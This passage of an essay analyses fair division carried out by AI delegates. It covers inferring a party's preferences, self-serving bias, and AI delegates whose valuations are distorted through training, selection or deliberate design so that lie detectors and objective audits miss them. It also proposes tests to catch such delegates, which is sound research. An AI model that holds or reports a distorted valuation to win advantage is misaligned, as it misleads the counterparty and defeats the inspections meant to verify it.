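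Research on the Jacobian lens offers some hope that such delegates are possible. When researchers suppressed the part of a model that the lens can read, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with complex reasoning, which suggests that its more deliberate thinking depends on that part. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and suppressing the new concepts in its activations largely undid the improvement. So developers can make some progress towards delegates whose readable thoughts guide their behaviour. The experiment provides less evidence about what happens when a developer only wants those thoughts to look good.

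Keeping AI systems readable may also make them less efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a more efficient design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it produces any text. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning monitorable. Without one, a company that keeps its models readable could fall behind competitors that don't.

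A delegate that only divides resources faces less of this pressure. It doesn't have to write software or beat other products to market, and parties dividing galaxies can wait a few years for it to finish. It can also be a somewhat worse negotiator. An honest division gives A 8.3 points more than an equal split of each region, so A still benefits if it loses fewer than 8.3 points by using a readable delegate.

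Estimating what unfamiliar regions are worth to the principal is the hardest part to make readable. It takes broad knowledge of the regions and the principal, and the systems that have such knowledge today are large, opaque networks. Even if a short, readable program did the bargaining, B would still have to check the points that such a network gave the program.

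## Preferences that no inspection can settle

Even if B could read every number in A's delegate, B would still have to check whether they match what A wants. Sometimes no evidence could settle this. A's past choices may fit several valuations equally well, or A may not have made up its mind. Some standards of fairness also require B to compare A's satisfaction with its own, and the two have no common scale.

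### The same choices from different wants

Suppose B has watched A make choices for decades. When A must choose between all of region Y and a fraction of region X, it chooses X whenever the fraction is more than 43 percent. Perhaps A values X at 70 points and Y at 30, and chooses well, since 43 percent of 70 is about 30. Or perhaps A values X at 51 and Y at 49, but always overestimates what it will get out of X by a factor of 2.24 relative to Y. Both explanations predict the same choices.

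A has a motive to promote the second explanation, because a valuation of 51/49 would win A nearly all of X if B is honest. A could publish its entire history and say that much of what it did was a mistake.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is general. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants to take it. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the agent wants. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, and watching the agent in more situations may not help.

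Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann applied this rule to explanations of an agent's behaviour, each of which pairs a set of preferences with a way of choosing. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that the rule favours absurd explanations. One of the simplest is that the agent wants nothing and happens to behave this way. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the agent wants the reverse and always picks what it likes least. They also argue that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but offer this only as a conjecture.

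Fair division assumes that nobody is worse off with more territory, which rules out the opposite explanation. But this assumption is not enough to distinguish a competent party at 70/30 from a biased one at 51/49.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about these results, draws a comparison with physics, where physicists can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. But even when two valuations predict the same choices, which one the division uses matters to A and B, because up to 11 points depend on it.

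People judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observation. A and B could write some into their agreement, for example that choices A made before it had an accurate survey of X don't count, but they would have to do so before either knew whom the assumption would favour. Rival value systems may also share few such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

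### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

B can learn more if it assumes something about A's mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions different kinds of data can distinguish when the amount of data is unlimited.

If A makes no mistakes and always chooses between whole regions, B learns only how A ranks them. Gambles can also reveal A's exchange rate between X and Y. If A cares only about its average number of points, the smallest chance of getting X for which A would give up Y depends on that rate.

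Surprisingly, B can also learn more from a party that makes random mistakes than from one that makes none. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake:

P(x over y) = e^(βu(x)) / (e^(βu(x)) + e^(βu(y))),

where u is the value of an option in points and β measures how careful the party is. If β is 0.05, a party at 70/30 picks X over Y 88 percent of the time, and a party at 51/49 does so only 52 percent of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals how large the difference in value is.

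A much more careful party, with a β of 1 and values of 51 for X and 49 for Y, would also pick X 88 percent of the time. B can tell the two parties apart by offering a choice between Y and nothing. The careful party would almost never turn Y down, while the careless party, with values of 70 for X and 30 for Y, would do so 18 percent of the time.

But this works only if A's mistakes follow the model, and the biased party in the earlier example doesn't make random mistakes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that when a demonstrator departs slightly from the assumed model, the results have a bias that no number of demonstrations can remove.

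B may also misread A's choices if it doesn't know what A believes or how patient it is. A might choose X because it thinks X contains more heavy elements, or because X will pay off in a trillion years and A doesn't mind waiting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that even with only two situations and two possible actions, it takes eleven numbers to describe a party's rewards, beliefs and patience, but its behaviour provides only two. Economists get a unique answer by assuming values for enough of these numbers, but A and B might disagree about what to assume.

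Watching A in several environments can help, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) lists research that does this. But A has so far acted only on Earth. Suppose every mine A ever opened was equally likely to yield iron or gold. A party that values iron at 10 and gold at 0 would then open the same mines as a party that values each at 5. If the mines in region X yield only iron, X is worth twice as much to the first party as to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a party's rewards depend on the results of its actions, and actions have different results in a new environment, its behaviour in the old one may reveal almost nothing about what it wants in the new one.

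A might also still be learning how to use space. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer preferences from someone whose early choices are poor but improve over time. It gives methods with guarantees in some cases and proves that none is possible in others.

### Points without a common scale

Suppose B overcomes all these problems and can predict every choice A would make, including between gambles. It still wouldn't know whether A cares more about the division than B does. A party's choices determine its utility function u only up to a change of scale and starting point:

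u′ = c·u + d, with c > 0.

Both functions describe the same party, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A's mistakes don't reveal the scale either, because in the Boltzmann model only the product of β and u affects behaviour. A party that rarely errs may care a lot or may just be careful.

Some standards of fairness don't depend on the scale of each party's points. Each party judges envy-freeness and proportionality by its own valuation alone, so doubling all of A's points doesn't change either result, as long as getting nothing counts as zero. Other standards require comparing A's points with B's, so doubling A's points can change the result.

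| Standard | Both parties have 100 points | A's points count double |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | A needs half of the whole by its own valuation | No change |
| Envy-free | A must not prefer B's share | No change |
| Highest product | A gets X, B gets Y | No change |
| Equal satisfaction | A gets 83% of X, B gets the rest | A gets 53% of X, B gets the rest |
| Greatest total | A gets X, B gets Y | A gets both regions |

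A would have reason to claim strong feelings under the greatest-total standard and weak ones under equal satisfaction. No inspection could refute either claim.

Adjusted winner equalizes the two parties' point totals, but it avoids the problem of scale by giving each party 100 points to distribute. Giving them the same number is a decision about fairness, and no inspection could show that A's 100 points matter as much as B's.

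The parties therefore have less to verify if they care only about avoiding envy. If A gets X and B gets Y, B only has to check that A prefers X to Y. A does not envy B whether A values X and Y at 70/30 or 51/49. With n parties, A's share is proportional if A is risk-neutral and would rather have it than a one-in-n chance of everything. Neither check requires measuring A's exchange rate between X and Y.

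Envy-freeness can still leave much of the original dispute open. Suppose A values X at 70 and Y at 30, while B values each at 50. If B gets Y and the rest of X, the division is envy-free whether A gets 72 percent of X or all of it. The parties need a further standard to choose among these divisions, and many such standards require more information. People may also care most about the standards that are hardest to verify. *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2009) reports experiments in which people bargained freely over how to divide things, and comparisons between people played the dominant role.

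### Parties that haven't made up their minds

A may also have no settled valuation for B to find. Its preferences may be *incomplete*, meaning that it neither prefers one option to the other nor considers them equally good. We can tell this apart from indifference by making one option slightly better. If A is indifferent between X and Y, it will prefer X once we add a single star to it. If A still can't choose, its preferences are incomplete. This seems likely when A must weigh a galaxy full of pleasure against a galaxy full of freedom.

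A's delegate could declare a range, such as 55 to 75 points for X. The effect on A depends on how the rule treats ranges. Suppose the rule requires a division to be envy-free under every valuation in the range, and B splits its points 50/50. A must then get at least 10/11 of X. A party whose true valuation was 70/30 would get at least 63.6 points by pretending to be undecided, compared with 58.3 by being honest under adjusted winner.

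The rule could discourage this by using the end of the range that is worst for A. Adjusted winner would then treat A's valuation as 75/25 and give it 80 percent of X. But if A later settled on 55/45, its share would be worth only 44 points. A wide range can also prevent the parties from gaining anything from their different tastes. If A declared 40 to 75, which includes B's own 50, only an equal split of both regions would be envy-free by every valuation.

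Other preferences form only when someone asks about them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They also cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. If A is like this, whoever writes the questions partly determines its valuation. A and B could agree on the questions together, put them to A in several orders, and treat the spread of answers as the range of A's valuation.

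A value system may also have a definite view today but expect to change it after more reflection. Suppose A thinks it is equally likely to end up at 90/10 or 50/50. If A cares only about its average number of points, its delegate can reasonably declare the average, 70/30. Against a B at 50/50, adjusted winner gives A 5/6 of X. That share will be worth 75 points if A settles on 90/10, but only 41.7 if it settles on 50/50. A division that looks fair today would have an even chance of leaving A with less than half of the whole by its own later valuation.

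The parties could wait until A has finished reflecting. A and B would each get 64.3 points if A settled on 90/10 and 50 if it settled on 50/50, for an average of 57.1. They would each give up about 1.2 points on average, but A would no longer risk ending up with less than half. Waiting would suit a party that worries about the worst case. But it would also give A time to arrive at 51/49, and B would have to work out whether A had sincerely changed its mind.

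The delegate of an undecided principal should declare a range of valuations, or their probabilities if the principal can estimate them, because a single number would imply more certainty than the principal has. A and B need to agree beforehand how the rule will treat uncertainty. Otherwise, a party could gain by exaggerating its uncertainty, and a party that reports its uncertainty honestly could lose.

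### People show more than they can say

Even people with settled preferences may describe them badly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people from their choices or from their written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants then chose from 13 new pairs. Separate copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, predicted these later choices, each using different information.

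| What the AI agent received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices predicted slightly better than written instructions, a statistically significant difference, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results. As few as two earlier choices predicted as well as the instructions did, provided the choices weren't too easy. AI-written instructions did about as well as the choices, so text can evidently carry the information, but people struggle to write it down. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546.

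The advantage of agents with past choices over agents with written instructions was larger for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, the standard model of rational choice under risk. Ellis and Huang counted between zero and four violations per person. Each violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for agents with written instructions, but only 2.6 for agents with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

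To check whether A's delegate represents A faithfully, B should ask for A's past choices as well as A's stated valuation. An AI system could summarize those choices for the delegate to follow, and B could check the summary against them. But B can't learn much from A's approval of its own delegate. When participants chose between two agents that differed in accuracy, only 56 percent picked the more accurate one to act for them, which was not significantly better than guessing.

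The participants also wanted the agents to understand them, because their bonus could depend on it. A party dividing galaxies, A, may want to be misunderstood. If A knows that B will study its choices, it can choose like a party at 51/49 whenever the stakes are small. The best evidence would be choices that A made before it expected any division.

Even then, the test would be crude. Suppose B asks A and its delegate whether they would accept various fractions of X in exchange for Y, with the fractions spread evenly from zero to one. A delegate that values X and Y at 60/40 would give the same answer as a principal who values them at 70/30 about 76 percent of the time. The agents in the experiment matched their principals roughly as often, and nobody had tried to distort those agents. The comparison is loose because the experiment used small gambles, but B could easily mistake a ten-point lie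 for an ordinary failure to understand the principal. A delegate at 51/49 would match only 47 percent of the time and would stand out.

### Would catching large lies be enough?

Perhaps B only needs to rule out large lies, without measuring A's valuation precisely. This defence has some force under adjusted winner, where a five-point lie gains A very little and a ten-point lie gains A only about half as much as reporting 51/49.

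The defence fails if the parties want a truthful mechanism. Caragiannis and colleagues found that catching only large lies doesn't make any new truthful rules possible. In *When Are Local Incentive Constraints Sufficient?*, Carroll (2011) showed a similar result that also covers randomized rules. It holds when the possible valuations form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible valuations is also possible. Valuations of X and Y form such a set if a party's valuation can be anywhere between 0/100 and 100/0.

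But Carroll also showed that the result can fail when large gaps separate the possible valuations. Suppose A must belong to one of two ideologies, one at 70/30 and the other at 51/49, and inspectors catch every lie of more than ten points. Neither type can pass as the other, so B can trust A's report. But if some parties are at 60/40, a party at 70/30 can pass as one of them, and a party at 60/40 can pass as 51/49. Catching only large lies is therefore more useful for telling apart a few distinct value systems than for measuring where a party falls on a continuous scale.

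An inspector's usefulness also depends on which direction of lying it can catch. Fotakis and Zampetakis, in *Truthfulness Flooded Domains and the Power of Verification for Mechanism Design*, call symmetric verification "essentially useless in virtually all domains". Verification is symmetric if, whenever one type can pass as another, the second can also pass as the first. Verification that prevents lies in only one direction can be much more powerful. For example, if B is known to be at 50/50, A gains only by understating its interest in X. B could ask for evidence that A values X at 70 points or more, such as what A has already sacrificed to reach it. A could still exaggerate its interest, but would only lose by it.

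Choosing the right test requires knowing which way A wants to lie, which depends on B's valuation. If B's valuation is 80/20, A benefits from overstating its interest in X. A gets 53.3 points by reporting 70/30 honestly and 56.0 by reporting 79/21, and evidence that A values X at 70 or more wouldn't prevent this. The parties would first have to establish which of them cares more about X.

The defence also assumes a true valuation against which to measure the size of a lie. If A says its past choices were biased, a report of 51/49 could be honest or wrong by 19 points, and the same record is consistent with both. If A is genuinely undecided between 55 and 75 points for X, no number in that range is clearly a lie. Yet adjusted winner would give A 95 percent of X if it reported 55, and only 80 percent if it reported 75.

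## Delegates that sincerely hold a distorted valuation

A *self-deceptive* delegate reports what it believes about its principal's valuation, but that belief is distorted in the principal's favour. For example, if A's valuation is 70/30 but A's delegate believes it is 51/49, the delegate can report 51/49 without lying. Three other delegates could give B the same report.

| Delegate | What it believes A wants | What it reports | Source of the error |
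|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 70/30 | 51/49 | It chooses to misreport |
| Self-deceptive | 51/49 | 51/49 | Something pushed its belief towards whatever helps A |
| Honestly mistaken | 51/49 | 51/49 | An accident that could as easily have hurt A |
| Built to want 51/49 | Possibly 70/30 | 51/49, as its own objective | Its builder chose the objective |

In a single division, B can't tell a self-deceptive delegate from a mistaken one, but over many cases a pattern should appear. If a delegate misjudges its principal in five separate disputes and every error helps the principal, the chance of that happening by accident is 1 in 32. The direction of the error should also depend on the opponent. If B's valuation is 50/50, A gains when its delegate underestimates how much A wants region X, but if B's valuation is 80/20, A gains when the delegate overestimates it.

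### Why looking for lies doesn't help

Many inspection methods look for a gap between what a delegate reports and what it believes, but a self-deceptive delegate has no such gap. It would write in its reasoning that A cares about X and Y almost equally, a probe for its estimate of A's points would read 51, and an audit for hidden objectives would find none. The delegate passes the execution and objective checks and fails only on fidelity.

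Inspectors might still catch a self-deceptive delegate if a more accurate estimate survived somewhere in its network. For example, one part might register that A has always chosen X while another part discounts this evidence. But if no such trace exists, a test for lying, however good, flags the delegate only as often as it wrongly flags honest ones. Suppose that rate is 5 percent, and a party whose delegate fails the test gets half of each region. Against an honest B, A then averages 68.3 points with a self-deceptive delegate and 57.9 with an accurate one.

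### The theory that self-deception helps people deceive

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Someone who believes a false story doesn't have to keep track of the truth as well, and doesn't show the nervousness that can expose a liar. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel set out the theory at length in 2011.

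People can deceive themselves by avoiding learning the truth. This answers one objection, that self-deception seems impossible because a person would have to know the truth in order to hide it from themselves. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others about their performance overestimated it more. When they could look for information about how they had done, they also searched in ways that made flattering feedback more likely.

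Another objection is that overconfidence has a simpler explanation, which is that it feels good. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether having a reason to persuade others makes people more overconfident. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two of their group of four, and accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a prize. Those who expected to persuade employers gave an average estimate of 62.0 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for the others. An accurate average would have been 50 percent.

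This difference was no longer statistically significant without one unusually pessimistic participant. But it appeared again when this part of the experiment was repeated with 400 other people. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 60.8 percent, and the rest averaged 54.4 percent.

Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They gave the would-be persuaders feedback that was sometimes wrong at random, so some became more confident than others who had done equally well. Each persuader then met with employers and told them, in one sentence, their own chance of being in the top two. An extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about a third of a point. Roughly half of this effect came from the number the persuader stated, and the rest from how they came across.

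A third objection is that people are bad at spotting lies, at least in laboratories, so an ordinary liar has little to gain from believing the lie. If so, Trivers's argument may apply better to AI delegates than to people. The more reliably B can detect lies in A's delegate, the greater the advantage of a delegate that sincerely holds the distorted valuation. However, the experiment doesn't confirm this part of the theory. In some sessions, employers took a three-minute course in spotting lies, and confidence then seemed to make no difference to their estimates. That result is hard to interpret because of a mistake in randomizing the feedback in those sessions.

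### Bargainers who believe in their own side

People also distort their judgements of what is fair. In a 1979 experiment, participants learned that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours, and then said how much the second person should be paid. They suggested $35.24 on average if they had done the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 if someone else had.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) is the best-known study of this bias in bargaining. Pairs of students negotiated a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case and knew that the other had the same pages. Each then stated what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing within $5,000. They had half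 an hour to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the experiment varied only when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the testimony, and others after reading it and making their estimates. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The researchers had expected this because they thought it would be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later.

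Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role again made settlement less likely, and the students' biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, but the evidence seems stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

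A simple exercise can reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 49 pairs of business students and had about half of the pairs list the weaknesses of their own side before bargaining. Of these pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. Plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award exceeded defendants' by an average of $4,676 with the exercise and $21,783 without it. The exercise also told students that people in their position tend to be too optimistic, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

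People who argue on someone else's behalf, as delegates do, show the bias too. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) studied 391 law students who were randomly assigned sides in a mock Supreme Court argument. More than half of those arguing for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with less than a fifth of those arguing for the respondent. Most had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier. Reminding them to answer as a "neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference.

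The law students' bias is weaker evidence for Trivers's explanation, since they gave their predictions anonymously after the argument was over and had nobody left to persuade. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, likewise found that the bias persists after people give up their role. This persistence fits better with the view that people fit evidence into a coherent story and then keep the story. The distortion matters for fair division whichever explanation is right.

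A rough calculation shows how much harm it could do. Without the exercise, the two sides' guesses in the lawsuit differed by about 22 percent of the amount in dispute. Suppose A and B, whose true valuations are 70/30 and 50/50, each misjudge their own wants in their own favour by half that gap, or 11 points. A then sincerely reports 59/41 and B reports 61/39, so adjusted winner gives most of X to B and the rest of X and all of Y to A. Each gets only 41.7 true points. If each misjudged by about 2 points, as the smaller gap would suggest, each would get 58.3, the same as with accurate reports. This is only an illustration, because guesses about a judge aren't preferences.

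The outcome is also harder to repair than one produced by two liars. Two liars who each hold 41.7 points know that they would both gain by swapping shares. The self-deceived parties each believe that their own share is worth 50.8 points and the other 49.2, so both would refuse to swap.

### How an AI delegate could end up this way

An AI delegate could acquire such a belief without anyone intending it. The routes below are conjecture, though experiments support some of the steps.

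The simplest way for a delegate to acquire a distorted valuation is to learn from a flattering record. A government may describe itself as devoted to science and say that it wants Y for research, while its budgets have always favoured projects that need X. A delegate that learns from the government's speeches will underestimate how much the government wants X. The government may believe its own speeches, in which case the delegate copies its self-deception. Ellis and Huang found that written instructions are a worse guide to people's preferences than past choices, even when people want to be understood.

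Rewarding a delegate for good settlements could have a similar effect. Suppose A's engineers train it in practice negotiations against a B at 50/50, and penalize it whenever a lie detector finds a gap between its report and its belief. If it believes A is at 70/30 and says so, it wins 58.3 points. If it believes 70/30 but reports 51/49, it wins 69.3 minus the penalty. If it comes to believe 51/49 and reports that, it wins the full 69.3. Training adjusts the delegate towards whatever scores well, so a penalty meant to make its reports honest could change its beliefs instead.

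A weak point in this argument is that the engineers need a good estimate of A's valuation to count A's true points in each practice negotiation, and they could also use that estimate to check the delegate's beliefs. The danger is greater if they reward something cruder, such as how much territory the delegate wins or how pleased A's officials are with the deal.

Selection alone would be enough to give A a delegate that sincerely holds a distorted valuation. Suppose A commissions ten delegates whose estimates of its 70 points for X are accurate on average but vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A tries all ten in practice negotiations and keeps the one that gets the best deal. On average, that delegate will estimate A's valuation at about 62/38, and it will win A about 62 points from an honest B. Each of the ten made an honest mistake, and A only picked the delegate that seemed to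 negotiate best. A might not notice the error, since Ellis and Huang's participants could barely tell which of two agents understood them better.

A delegate might also interpret evidence differently once it is assigned a side, as the law students did. Gilg and colleagues showed that a few words in a prompt can change which tasks a model prefers. This makes it plausible that a delegate's beliefs about its principal could shift too, but a change in preferences is a different effect, and the size of any shift in beliefs is unknown.

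### Asking the delegate about itself

B could ask the delegate whether its estimate is biased, but the evidence on how well models describe their own preferences is mixed. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, models' stated preferences predicted their further choices but not their effort. In Ford and colleagues' study, which used a task closer to a delegate's job, models gave contradictory answers about what another person wanted.

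Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't solve the problem, because a delegate that believes A's valuation is 51/49 would accurately report that belief. B also needs to know how the delegate came to believe it. Training can change a network's weights without giving it any memory of why they changed, so the delegate may be unable to tell B.

People have similar trouble correcting for their own bias. Babcock and Loewenstein told bargainers about self-serving bias, but this didn't make the bargainers less biased or more likely to settle. Babcock and colleagues report that the bargainers expected their opponents to show the bias but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

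### Tests that don't depend on catching a lie

AI delegates allow a test that would be hard to run on a human advocate, because several copies can start from the same point and take different roles. Spamann notes that random assignment reveals bias even when nobody knows the right answer, because if two sides make systematically different predictions, at least one must be wrong. B could give copies of A's delegate the same record of A's behaviour, and tell one that it represents A, another that it represents B, and a third that it represents nobody. B could also vary what the copies hear about B's valuation. A's tastes don't depend on B's, so if the delegate's estimate of A's points for X is higher when it is told that B's valuation is 80/20 rather than 50/50, the delegate is adjusting its beliefs to suit the negotiation.

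A self-deceptive delegate isn't trying to pass the test, so B wouldn't need to disguise it as carefully as one meant to catch a liar. But the test finds only distortion that depends on the role. If training has fixed the belief at 51/49, or the record is slanted, every copy will give the same wrong answer.

The parties could instead try to prevent the distortion by settling valuations before anyone knows what would be convenient to believe. In the lawsuit, half of the students could read the testimony without knowing their side. A can't forget that it is A, but it can fix its valuation before it learns B's valuation or the division rule, and it then doesn't know which distortion would favour it. *Behind the veil of ignorance* (Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2011) surveyed students in the United States and China about who should bear the costs of slowing climate change, and each group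 favoured its own country. It also posed the problem with the countries' identities hidden. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues) found that people were less self-serving about who should get scarce medical resources when they reasoned as if they didn't know who they would be.

Rivals that have studied each other for decades may know too much for this to work, and their biases may predate the negotiation. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which also found self-serving views of what was fair. The two sides had to judge which other districts were comparable, and no one could ask them to do so before they knew whether they were teachers or employers.

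Another check is to have independent teams build delegates for A from the same record. If A's own delegate puts A at 51/49 and three others put it between 68/32 and 72/28, A's training or selection process has probably distorted the result. This check would expose the delegate that A picked from ten, which the test with copies would miss. But a slanted record would slant all of the delegates, and any built from the same language model might share its errors too.

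The choice of teams also matters, because a team that B hired might be biased the other way and put A's valuation at 85/15. The disagreement would show that someone was wrong, but not who. Spamann notes that when advocates for two sides disagree, it may be that only one is biased, so the average of their estimates may be wrong. Teams would be better placed to judge if they didn't know whose valuation they were estimating or what it was for.

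Only outside evidence can correct a slanted record. The best evidence is what A chose before it expected any division, especially when it gave up something valuable, though such choices may not reveal a ten-point error. This evidence is weakest for unfamiliar regions and for tastes that have really changed. A can also dismiss its old choices as mistakes, and would do so sincerely if it were self-deceived.

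A self-deceptive delegate's behaviour after the division reveals less than a liar's would. Suppose B again offers 10.5 percent of Y for 10 percent of X. A liar whose true valuation is 70/30 has to refuse, which contradicts its report, or accept a loss. A self-deceptive delegate accepts because it estimates that A gains slightly, and so passes the test. A loses true points on each such trade, and a few trades would cancel what A had gained from the distortion. A then has good reason to overrule its delegate, and doing so would give B the evidence that the delegate could not. But if A shares the delegate's belief, A may need long experience of the two regions to change its mind, and by then the parties may be unable to reverse the division.

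Penalties can't deter a delegate that doesn't know its valuation is distorted, although they might make its principal more careful about training and selection. Correcting the valuation would work better. If a delegate's estimate depends on whom it represents, the parties can apply the division rule to the estimate from copies that weren't told whom they represent. This removes the gain from the distortion, and nobody has to prove intent to cheat.

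## Why a party may gain by building a delegate that misrepresents it

A delegate can have a distorted valuation by accident or because its principal built it that way. If A values regions X and Y at 70/30 but builds a delegate that really does value them at 51/49, B's inspectors will find nothing wrong. Against an honest B, A still gets 69.3 points instead of the 58.3 it would get with an accurate delegate.

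This is the most serious objection to replacing truthful mechanisms with transparent delegates, because it holds even if the inspection is perfect. The delegate really does want 51/49, so better tools for reading neural networks would only make B more certain of that. To expose A, B would have to find out what A itself wants.

### A visible delegate is a commitment

Shading in this example is a game of Chicken, so each party wants to commit first and wants the other to see the commitment. Once B can see that A's delegate is fixed at 51/49, B gains little by sending anything other than an honest delegate.

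If neither party can move first, each may have to choose between an honest delegate and its distorted one without seeing the other's choice. Two outcomes are stable when only one party distorts. In the only other stable pattern, both choose at random, with A sending the distorted delegate 39 percent of the time and B 56 percent. Both distort in about a fifth of cases. On average across all cases, A gets 53.9 points and B 55.3, so together they lose a little under half of what they could have gained over an equal split.

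The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that someone can bargain more effectively through an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or whose incentives differ from the principal's. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

An objective is also a stronger commitment than a single false report, because it governs which offers the delegate refuses. Suppose that if talks fail, the parties split every region equally, which is worth 50 points to each of them. A itself would accept 72 percent of X and none of Y, which is worth 50.4 points to it. But a 51/49 delegate offered none of Y would refuse anything below 98 percent of X. B can read the delegate and see that the refusal isn't a bluff. B then does slightly better by giving up 98 percent of X than by letting the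 talks fail.

### Managers who don't maximize profit

Economists worked out the theory of strategic delegation by studying firms. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm's owners can make more profit by hiring a manager who cares about something other than profit. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd reached a similar result in 1987 for managers whose pay depends on both profits and sales.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is $60 minus $1 for every unit the two firms sell in total. If both managers maximize profit, each sells 20 units and earns $400. Now suppose one owner pays its manager a bonus of $12 per unit sold and cuts the rest of the manager's salary to make up for it. That manager wants to sell more, and the rival responds by selling less. The first firm sells 28 units and earns $448, while the rival sells 16 and earns $256. If both owners offer the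 bonus, each firm sells 24 units and earns $288.

Unlike the case of A and B, which is a game of Chicken, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an owner whose rival offers the bonus earns $288 by offering it too and $256 by not offering it. We can therefore expect both owners to distort their managers' incentives. The useful direction of distortion depends on the market. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners want managers who compete less aggressively. Similarly, A gains from a delegate that understates A's interest in X when B is at 50/50, and from one that overstates it when B is at 80/20.

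Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) applied the same idea to bargaining. They considered two parties who divide a single good by the product rule and can misstate how quickly their satisfaction levels off as they get more. Suppose A's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, while B's rises in proportion to its share. The product rule gives A a third of the good if A is honest, but half if A sends a delegate whose satisfaction rises in proportion to its share. Crawford and Varian showed that each party does best by claiming that its satisfaction rises in proportion, whatever the other does, so they split the good equally. A great power that cares about the order of magnitude of its holdings would therefore want a delegate whose satisfaction rises in proportion to them.

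With a single good, these distortions cancel out and waste nothing. Joel Sobel (1981) extended the analysis to several goods and found that the stable outcomes include the one a market would produce if both parties started with equal budgets. In the example, A would buy all of X and B all of Y, giving A 70 points and B 50. The product rule gives the same result if both are honest, but honesty is not stable. Against an honest A, B could send a 69/31 delegate and get 63.8 points. A therefore needs a distorted delegate to keep its fair share under the product rule. If A sends a 51/49 delegate, B can gain no more than one point by distorting its own.

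All of these strategies work better if the other side can see them. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that an agent's contract often can't serve as a commitment when the other side can't observe it, though there are exceptions. If B can't read A's delegate, A can announce that it wants 51/49 and then send any delegate it likes. B therefore has no reason to adjust to the announcement, and A gains nothing more from delegating than from reporting in person. Inspection makes A's delegate readable so that B can trust it, but this also makes a distorted delegate an effective commitment.

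### Choosing a delegate is a way of reporting

The objection applies well beyond this example. The following argument is an inference from the impossibility theorem for truthful division, not a published result.

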